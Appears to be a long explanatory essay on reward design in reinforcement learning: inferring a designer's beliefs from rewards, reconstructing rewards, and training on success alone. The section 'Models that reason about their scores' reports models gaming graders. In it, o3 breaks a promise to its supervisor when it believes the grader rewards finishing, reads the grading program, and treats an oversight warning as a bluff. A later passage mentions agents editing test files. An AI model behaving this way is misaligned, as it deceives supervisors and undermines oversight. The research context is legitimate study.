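The program picked the rewards at random in the simple tests, and the researchers set them in the harder ones. The results therefore show that the inference helps in a world built to match its assumptions, but they don't show that human designers choose rewards the way the formula describes.

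### What the inference takes for granted

The observer has to know the training environment. In the small example, the same written reward gave the observer either 0.84 bits of information or none, depending on whether the map had lava. The trained system may be a well-placed observer, since it was trained in that environment.

She also needs a list of the rewards that the designer could have written instead. The formula divides by a total over all of them, and including each reward requires working out how an agent would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of alternatives. The other treats the behaviour that the written reward produces as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning. The true aim must also be among the candidates. If the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green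 and blue, there may be no weighted sum of the three that rewards grass, dirt and lava as Alice wants.

Finally, the observer assumes that someone chose the reward and chose it fairly well. Trial and error partly fits this assumption, because designers keep a reward when the trained agent behaves well in their simulator. This may be why sensible teams published driving rewards that favour a crash over staying parked. But the model treats mistakes as independent slips, and real mistakes can be systematic. With a high β, the observer would assume that even the drink-forever reward from Booth and colleagues' study was well chosen.

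### From a pattern to an author

Inverse reward design assumes that the reward has a designer. An observer who sees only a stream of rewards must first decide whether anyone designed them, and a regular pattern isn't enough to settle that. Suppose an agent loses a point for every metre it climbs and regains one for every metre it descends. These rewards have the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, which a designer might use to help an agent learn. But a ball rolling over frictionless hills loses and regains kinetic energy in the same way, without anyone having designed the pattern.

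The observer can compare the two explanations by their odds:

odds of an author afterwards = odds before × P(pattern | author) / P(pattern | rival explanation)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 favours an author, and one below 1 favours the rival. The table gives invented examples. Only the 1% and 3.4% are calculated, by treating all three-figure values, and all cycles of 2 to 30 whole days, as equally likely.

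| Pattern | Rival explanation | Chance with an author | Chance under the rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backward move cancels a forward one | The term measures height | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| A weight has one significant figure, such as 0.500 | It is a physical quantity in arbitrary units | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Movement costs energy | A battery runs down | 60% | 90% | 0.7 |
| Mixing languages in a proof costs reward | The cost is part of the mathematics | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
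| Training stops every seventh day | Some natural cycle | 40% | 3.4% | 12 |
| A new penalty closes the loophole that the agent has just used | The world changes at random | 30% | 1% | 30 |

Round weights are good evidence that an author chose them, if the observer sees them in the units the author used. Rescaling during training hides round numbers, although it preserves the ratio between two weights. Round numbers also occur without an author choosing them when the reward counts whole objects. They don't show that the author was human, since GPT-4 writes them too.

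A reward term unrelated to the goal is evidence of a designer only if the world would not impose the same penalty anyway. An energy penalty is weak evidence, because movement uses energy whether or not a designer cares about it. A penalty for mixing languages is much better evidence, because a proof that mixes two languages is just as valid. However, the observer must already know the goal to call a term unrelated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2010 finding by Singh and others that the best reward for an agent of limited ability can differ from the measure of success. A program that searches for rewards based only on the success they produce could therefore arrive at odd-looking terms that nobody chose.

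Daily stops could follow from daylight, but no obvious astronomical cycle lasts seven days, so weekly stops are stronger evidence of people. A step limit can also be evidence of people if it converts to a human unit of time. For example, if an agent acts 12 times a second and every episode ends after 43,200 steps, the limit is exactly one hour.

Changes in reward between training runs are the strongest evidence of a designer when they respond to what the agent did. If an agent learning to ride a bicycle rides in circles and the next run penalizes circling, a fixed law of nature would not explain the change. But evolution can also produce responses that look deliberate, and so can a program like Eureka, which revises rewards without a person reading each one. Such changes are therefore better evidence of some selection process than of a person choosing the rewards. The agent would also need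 some record of earlier runs to notice the changes.

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an author, then finds one round weight and a weekly stop. The likelihood ratios for these two patterns multiply to about 930, so her odds end up close to even. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the patterns are independent under each explanation. Ten round weights that all count whole objects, for example, are little more evidence than one, because they share a reason for being round.

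A language model hardly has to infer a designer from its rewards, because its training text already describes companies training language models and scoring their answers. If a model mentions its developer, that may therefore reveal nothing about what it learned from rewards.

### What trained systems know about themselves

In the corridor, someone who knows the task knows that the goal is cell 4. Someone who knows the reward also knows that the third step earns a reward of 3. Someone who knows the designer knows that she put the 3 there because she expected trouble. Experiments on trained systems have tested some of these kinds of knowledge much more than others.

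Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, found that language models could describe habits that researchers had trained into them, without any training in describing themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the tests. They trained models to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to get a player to say a secret word, and asked them questions such as whether they preferred risk or safety. The answers matched the training every time for the models trained on gambles and 85% of the time for those trained on insecure code. They matched 66% of the time for the secret word "ring" and 56% for "spring".

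These models knew something about their own behaviour, which is closest to knowing the task. The experiments didn't test whether they knew of a designer, and one question began "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way", which already implies one. The self-knowledge may also be quite shallow. The researchers got similar answers by adding a single fixed vector to a model's internal activity, and a vector that pushes a model towards risky choices might also make it more likely to say "risk" when asked about its preferences.

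*Looking Inward* (2024) gives some evidence of deeper self-knowledge. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. But even perfect self-prediction would not reveal a reward that does not affect behaviour, such as the corridor's bonus of 3.

### What outside observers have reconstructed

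Some differences between rewards do show in behaviour. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared trained models with four known strategies for gathering information. Models rewarded only for the outcome behaved most like an ideal planner, while those rewarded one step at a time, with γ = 0, behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. Raising γ made the models behave more like the ideal planner, but increases past a certain point made almost no difference. An observer could therefore distinguish short-sighted from far-sighted training, but not one high γ from another. A step-by-step reward designed to preserve the outcome goal also produced models that resembled the ideal planner, which is consistent with the theory of potential-based shaping.

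Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to reconstruct the reward itself. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new scoring function to rate the models' output after training above their output before it. The abstract reports that this function distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with up to 85% accuracy, while the main text reports 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

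The reconstructed scores matched the labels slightly better than the original classifier did. A perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the original, so this accuracy is better evidence that the observers recovered the task than that they recovered the reward. The observers also knew to look for toxicity and trained on a pool of 1,500 sentences, half of them toxic.

A stronger test is to train a new model with the reconstructed reward. For the smaller model, this reduced the chance of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward, so the reconstructed reward was about as useful as the original. However, the researchers show eight versions, out of 60 saved during fitting, that performed similarly well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. An observer can't tell from the outputs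 which of these the designers used.

Two later studies by overlapping teams tried to reduce this ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards and updated it over five rounds of data. The distribution narrowed with each round, which means the estimate became less uncertain, but it could still be wrong. A model trained on the first-round estimate learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken, off-topic text, but later estimates worked about as well as the original reward. Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. The method picked the more helpful answer in about 73% of pairs, and using a model eight times as large raised this by less than half a percentage point.

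In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs of answers that the reconstructed reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They proved that the added constraints leave fewer possible rewards. This helps only if the true reward is still among them. If the trained model's answer is the more toxic of a pair, the constraint favors rewards that score the more toxic answer higher.

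None of these reconstructions identifies a designer's reasons. A reward that penalises toxic text is equally consistent with a team worried about children and one worried about advertisers.

### Models that reason about their scores

Some recent models reason explicitly about who or what is scoring them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research examined versions of the o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of samples from alignment tests in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. Reasoning about scoring and oversight also became more common more widely. In one test it did so while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone didn't explain the increase.

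In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader, rather than whether it talks about the grader. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

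| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the reward, but those beliefs came from the documents. The experiment therefore shows how a model uses knowledge of its reward, not that it can work out the reward from training.

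Højmark and colleagues also review evidence that models pick up such knowledge without fake documents. Anthropic found that its Claude Fable 5 model internally distinguished between training environments that were easier and harder to cheat, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is better evidence of knowledge about the reward, or at least about its weak points. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it, which requires no inference.

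A dissenting post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, argues that many bad habits of deployed models are reflexes left over from training. A model that pursued reward flexibly would drop a habit once it learned that the user disliked it, but these habits persist. The author accepts that models can also adapt to what they think a grader wants. A reflex would still give an outside observer evidence of a past reward, even if the model knew nothing about that reward.

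Models' beliefs about the people behind the tests are much less reliable. OpenAI reports that o3 mentioned "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than it mentioned OpenAI, and seemed to use the word for almost anything to do with safety or testing. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a follow-up experiment, the late version of o3 sometimes followed a hint about the reward instead of its instructions, even after a warning that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some cases it decided the warning was a bluff. It inferred the designers' motives from the wording of the prompt and had no way to check its conclusion.

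Højmark and colleagues found a clearer case by accident. In an early experiment, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that a certain style of code was preferred under European law. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. It inferred what its developer wanted from documents about someone else's requirements, rather than from rewards.

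## Training on success alone

A designer who wants to keep her beliefs out of the rewards could delete every added term and reward only success. This works in the corridor, because the rewards become 0, 0, 0, 1 whichever step she thinks is hardest. But she added the terms to make training practical, and without them she needs another way to get the agent to its first success. That method may also reflect her beliefs.

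### Why a rare success teaches slowly

Suppose an untrained agent succeeds on average once in 10,000 episodes. Every failure scores 0, so the scores don't show which failures came closest, and the agent gets about one useful signal per 10,000 attempts. There is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 attempts include no success. The outcome of one such episode carries 0.0015 bits of information on average, so 10,000 outcomes carry about 15 bits. An agent that succeeds half the time can get one bit from every episode.

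Many language models learn from groups of attempts at the same question. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a common method, GRPO, which scores attempt i by comparing its reward with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it scores about 2.65 and each failure scores −0.38, so training makes the successful answer more likely. If all eight fail, they all score 0 and the model doesn't change. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. *RLVP* (2026) points out that the signal also disappears late in training, when every attempt in a group succeeds.

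### Learned replacements for hand-set numbers

A program can set for itself some of the numbers that a designer would otherwise choose. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents that play Atari video games. Designers of such agents often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, fix one discount factor, repeat each chosen action four times and simplify the screen image. The researchers replaced each of these choices with something the agent learns.

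Clipping changes the agent's objective. If a game gives 10 points for a small target and 400 for a large one, both become 1, and the agent learns to hit targets often rather than to score as many points as possible. Someone who sees only the clipped rewards also can't tell that the large target is worth 40 times as much in the game. The replacement, PopArt, keeps the original rewards and rescales the returns the agent learns from, using their running average and spread.

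To learn the discount factor γ, the program first makes an ordinary update with its current value. It then uses the next batch of experience to estimate how a slightly different γ would have changed the undiscounted return, and adjusts γ in the direction that would have increased that return.

Hessel and colleagues trained agents on 57 games, with eight runs per game. They started from an agent with all the learned components and replaced one component at a time.

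| Choice | Hand-set version | Learned version | Result on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward size | Clip to between −1 and 1 | Rescale returns | Clipping did clearly better, and raw rewards did very poorly |
| Discount factor | One tuned value | Adjust γ during training | Learned γ did slightly better, and no discounting did very poorly |
| Action repeats | Always 4 | Agent chooses, up to 6 | Almost equal, while agents without repeats stopped improving sooner |
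| Screen image | Shrink, remove colour, stack four frames | Network with a memory reads the full image | Learned version did best |

These are overall results, and some games showed the opposite. For example, the undiscounted agent did well at Bowling, and rescaling beat clipping by a wide margin in Centipede.

The researchers then moved two agents, one with all the learned components and one with all the usual hand-set ones, to 28 simulated control tasks without retuning them. The learned version did much better on average. It also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks overall, though that agent scored higher on a few. The hand-set choices evidently contained knowledge about Atari games that helped little or not at all elsewhere.

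When a program learns the discount factor γ, the final value is evidence about the task rather than the designer. The learned horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grew to around 1,000 steps in the tank game Robotank but shrank in the basketball game Double Dunk. The designers' beliefs still show in what they chose themselves, such as judging γ by the undiscounted return, the limit of six repeats, and the learning rate on Atari.

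### Success signals in games

The best-known case of learning from results alone is AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it a reward of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win at the end of each game, and no reward for capturing pieces or protecting the king. After 44 million training games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 28 and drew the other 72.

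Self-play partly made up for the lack of shaping rewards. AlphaZero played both sides, so every game that wasn't a draw gave it a win as well as a loss, and even early in training it never faced an opponent too strong to beat. A result of win, draw or loss can provide up to 1.58 bits of information, far more than the outcome of a task that the agent almost always fails.

Search made up for much of the missing feedback during a game. Before each training move, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and it learned to choose the moves that the search favoured, so it had something to learn from at every move. The search needs perfect knowledge of the rules, which the designers supplied.

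Silver and colleagues list the other knowledge they put in. They matched the network to the grid of the board and scaled the random noise in the search to the typical number of legal moves. They also set a maximum length for chess and shogi games, based on how long games typically last, and stopped any game that exceeded it, scoring it as a draw. Someone observing the training games could infer that estimate in the same way as any other time limit.

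Competition can also produce increasingly difficult tasks. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The objective didn't reward using boxes or ramps directly, but the designers had put both in the environment.

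### Relabelled goals in robotics

A robot with no opponent needs another source of early success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses failed attempts. If a robot pushes a box to the wrong place, its movements would have been right had that place been the target. The method, HER, stores each attempt twice, once with the original target and once with a target that the box reached. The agent takes the target as an input, so it can learn from both records how to reach targets in general.

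"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested its method, HER, on a row of switches, where the agent flips one switch at a time to match a target pattern. A row of 40 switches has about a trillion possible patterns. A standard learner solved the task with up to 13 switches, and adding HER raised the limit to 50.

A simulated robot arm then had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a target in the air. The reward was −1 on every step when the object was away from the target and 0 when it was there. This is the success signal minus a constant, and subtracting the constant doesn't change which behavior is best here because the learner treated every episode as if it continued past its end. The standard learner solved none of the three tasks without HER and solved all of them almost perfectly with it.

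The researchers also tried shaped rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. No agent solved any of the tasks with these rewards, with or without HER. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. The shaped reward differed greatly from the test of success, which was whether the object ended up close enough to the target. It also penalised the clumsy pushes an agent makes early in training, and some agents learned not to touch the box. The researchers tried only simple formulas and note that successful shaped rewards for such tasks are usually more complicated.

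An observer who saw only the data stored by HER would miss some of the designer's aims. In the version that worked best, about four in five stored steps were labeled with a target that the object had happened to reach, so the observer would find successes at places nobody had asked for.

The designers still used their knowledge of the task. They fixed the gripper's rotation because none of the tasks needed it. At first they could not train the lifting task, so they recorded one state with the box already in the gripper and started half the training episodes there. They later found this state unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air. Both the recorded start state and the choice of targets reflect the belief that grasping is the hard part.

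### Language models and checkable answers

For language models, the first successes usually come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If a pretrained model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers, and so provide a training signal. These early successes rely on knowledge from the many people who wrote the text, so they reveal little about whoever designed the reward.

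To study what happens when pretraining isn't enough, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, the model started at about 20% success, and all four training methods they tested solved the task. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, it never succeeded, and all four methods failed.

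Two of those methods were meant to reward individual reasoning steps. One has the model finish its answer several times from before a step and several times from after it, and rewards the step if the success rate rises. But when no attempt succeeds, both rates are 0 and so is the reward. The other method has a second model finish the answers. The researchers tried second models that could solve the hard graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. These produced rewards for many steps, but the model being trained still failed and often repeated the same characters or words. The researchers suspect that the second model and the model being trained worked too differently for one's progress to guide the other.

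Mixing in easier graphs worked, with no change to the success reward or the learning method. The choice of easier graphs mattered a great deal:

| Practice graphs mixed in | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | To solve the hard graphs too |
| Two branches of five nodes | To explore only two branches, often, before answering |
| Five branches of two nodes | To look up a neighbour in the list, without backtracking |

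A designer who picks the first set must know, or find out, that the hard task requires searching several branches and following each for several steps. The reward is the same for all three sets, so an observer has to look at the practice tasks to see what the designer knew. The experiments used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and an easy set that works may be harder to identify in a less structured subject.

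Designers can also reintroduce knowledge through demonstrations. *Minerva* (2026) trains models to answer questions about cyber threats. When a model gets a question wrong on every attempt, the system gives it the correct answer, has it write reasoning that leads to that answer, and trains it to produce the reasoning from the question alone. All four models tested left fewer questions entirely unsolved with this method than with GRPO. For one of them, increasing the attempts per question from 8 to 12 also helped, but less.

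Another option is partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends continuous rewards wherever possible because a right-or-wrong reward gives a failing model no indication of how to improve. But partial credit made almost no difference in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), where models had to disprove false mathematical claims by giving an example that meets all of a claim's conditions but violates its conclusion. With partial credit for meeting some conditions, 50.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 49.7% when models were rewarded only for success.

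The models differed more in how they failed. The model trained with partial credit declined to answer 2% of the time and often gave examples that met the conditions but didn't disprove the claim. The model trained on success alone declined 10% of the time. Partial credit makes a wrong attempt worth more than no attempt, while the success-only reward scores both as 0. A reward sets the relative value of a wrong answer and no answer even if its designer never compared them.

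Removing penalties has a similar effect. *RLVP* describes programs that fix software bugs and earn a reward if the result passes a hidden test. With that reward alone, a program that runs destructive commands along the way scores as well as one that doesn't, so an observer can't tell from the reward that the designer objects to those commands. The paper's method adds penalties for running destructive commands and editing the test files, and bonuses for measurable progress, so that a group of failed attempts can still provide a training signal.

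### Where the knowledge goes

Choosing start states is one of the simplest ways to supply knowledge that used to be in the reward. In the corridor of 101 cells, a coin-tossing agent takes 10,100 steps on average to reach the goal from cell 0, but only 200 if it starts in the cell next to the goal. Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor still rewards only success but begins some practice episodes just before the step she thinks is hardest. An observer who knows this habit and sees an episode start in cell 2 can infer that she thinks the third step is hardest. The observer gains the full 2 bits of information about her belief, even though the rewards contain none of it.

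In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) made the training world more helpful. In a hunting task, the agent gets a reward of 100 for picking up an axe and catching a deer. The researchers added tame deer that walk towards the agent. As it catches them, only the deer that run away remain, so the task gets harder while the reward stays the same. In tests on the original tasks, agents trained in helpful worlds did better than agents trained with shaped rewards. The tame deer still show that the designers thought the chase was the hard part.

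They also found a remedy that needs less knowledge of the solution, which is to make the world change more at random, for example by having deer move about by chance. Without restarts, agents often got stuck in corners, and in a salad-making task they solved none of the test problems, compared with 12% for agents with restarts. Agents learned much better with more randomness, and in one comparison success without restarts rose from 0% to 70%. Too much randomness hurt, so the designers still had to choose the amount.

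Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, measured how much training depends on design choices inside and outside the reward. They removed one choice at a time from three standard robot tasks, then tested every trained agent in a version of its task with none of the designers' help. Higher scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a column.

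| Choice removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Detailed reward, leaving a sparse one | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Designed action set | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Designed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied start states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

The humanoid kept 69% of its score with a sparse reward but only 1% without its designed action set, when the agent controlled the motor torques directly. A designed action set can contain a lot of knowledge that an observer wouldn't find in the reward. For one robot hand, the code turns each action into a target position within the joint's limits, smooths it and then calculates the torque.

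Each row removes one design choice and keeps the others, so the humanoid's 69% is also not a result for training on success alone. Park and colleagues argue that designers' help makes standard test tasks artificially easy, and they want researchers to include versions without it.

### What a success checker contains

A designer who trains on success alone still has to define success. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push or lift as successful if the box ended within 7 cm of its target, but allowed 20 cm for the sliding puck. The wider limit suggests that they thought a puck was harder to place precisely, since the arm can't correct its path once it is out of reach.

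The limit also affects how much skill a success requires. The sliding targets lay in a square with sides of 60 cm, and a circle with a radius of 20 cm covers about a third of that area. A robot that ignored the target and always slid the puck to the middle of the square would therefore succeed about a third of the time.

Test cases for software involve similar choices. For example, a designer might test a sorting program with an empty list, a list of repeated numbers and a list of a million entries. These tests show which mistakes the designer expected. If no test includes negative numbers, a program that mishandles them still earns the full reward.

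None of this counts as excess information, because the checker produces the bare success signal, but the checker can still reveal a lot about its author. *What Broke & Why* says a checking program is hard to cheat when it measures exactly what the designer wants. That condition is easier to meet when the designer wants a particular result in a chess game than when they want working software.

### What each removal costs

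Each row of the table covers one of the main choices. The last column lists common places where designers put the knowledge back, though a designer may use several of them or none.

| Choice removed | What an observer can no longer see | Cost in training | Where the knowledge tends to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping term | Where the designer thinks progress or difficulty lies | Ranges from little to complete failure, as with the robot hand | Start states, easier practice tasks, demonstrations |
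| Penalty | Which side effects she minds, and how much | Success may come as easily, but by routes she dislikes | The action set, or extra tests in the checker |
| Termination rule | Which states she regards as hopeless or unacceptable | Almost none for ANYmal, and 91% of the humanoid's score | Penalties, start states |
| Time limit | How long she expects an attempt to take | Agents can get stuck if nothing else restarts them | A deadline in the checker, or a world that changes by itself |
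| Discount factor | How far ahead she wants the agent to look, or what made training stable | Very poor results on most Atari games | A program that learns γ, or a time limit |
| Generated reward code | The language model's habits and hints from the prompt | Loses useful guidance on some tasks and harmful terms on others | The task description and the success measure |

Removing generated terms can help because they need not be potential-based, as Wang and colleagues note. Even a bonus that the agent can earn only once may make it prefer a different route.

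### Shaping that fades out

Designers can also use a shaping term early in training and then phase it out. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trained simulated bodies to compete in physical games. At first, a reward at every timestep encouraged basic skills such as standing and walking forward. The designers gradually reduced this reward to zero, so for most of training the agents learned from the result of the contest. In *CompetEvo* (2024), a similar system, the early reward usually reaches zero either halfway through training or at the end.

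A fading schedule, unlike a fixed weight, shows that the designer regarded the term as a training aid. Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined didn't make clear whether their terms were training aids. Exceptions to a schedule can be informative too. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) faded its shaping from 1 to 0 in every layout of a cooperative game except one, where it stopped at 0.5. An observer might guess that the designers found this layout harder to learn.

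In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), the program learns the weight on the shaping term instead of following a schedule. It can learn a good policy even if the term is harmful. The final weight then shows how useful the term proved in training, so only the term itself reflects the designer's opinion.

An agent can keep behaving as a shaping term taught it to after the term is removed. Suppose two equally long routes lead to a goal, and an early bonus teaches the agent to take the left one 99% of the time. Once the bonus is removed, both routes earn a reward of 1, so the agent gains nothing by switching. Even if the right-hand route were better, the agent would try it only about once in 100 episodes and so learn about it slowly. An observer who knows how strongly the bonus affects the agent, and who thought it equally likely to have been on either side, would gain about 0.92 bits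 of information about which side it was on from watching one episode, and none from the current rewards.

There is some evidence that training a policy with a detailed reward first helps after the reward changes. *DrS* (2024) took policies trained this way and trained them further with other rewards. All of them improved quickly at first, but with a reward only for completing stages of the task, the results still varied widely between runs.

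Later training can also erase early behaviour. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) rewarded a simulated robot arm for events it could not yet predict, so the reward kept changing as its predictions improved. The arm learned to push cubes, lift them and balance them on their edges, but new behaviour kept replacing the old. The later reward favoured different behaviour, whereas in the two-route example it was neutral. The researchers saved copies of the policy during training and found that a new agent could use them as skills, with results about as good as those from a hand-designed series of practice tasks. Such copies could also let an observer recover early behaviour that the final policy no longer shows.
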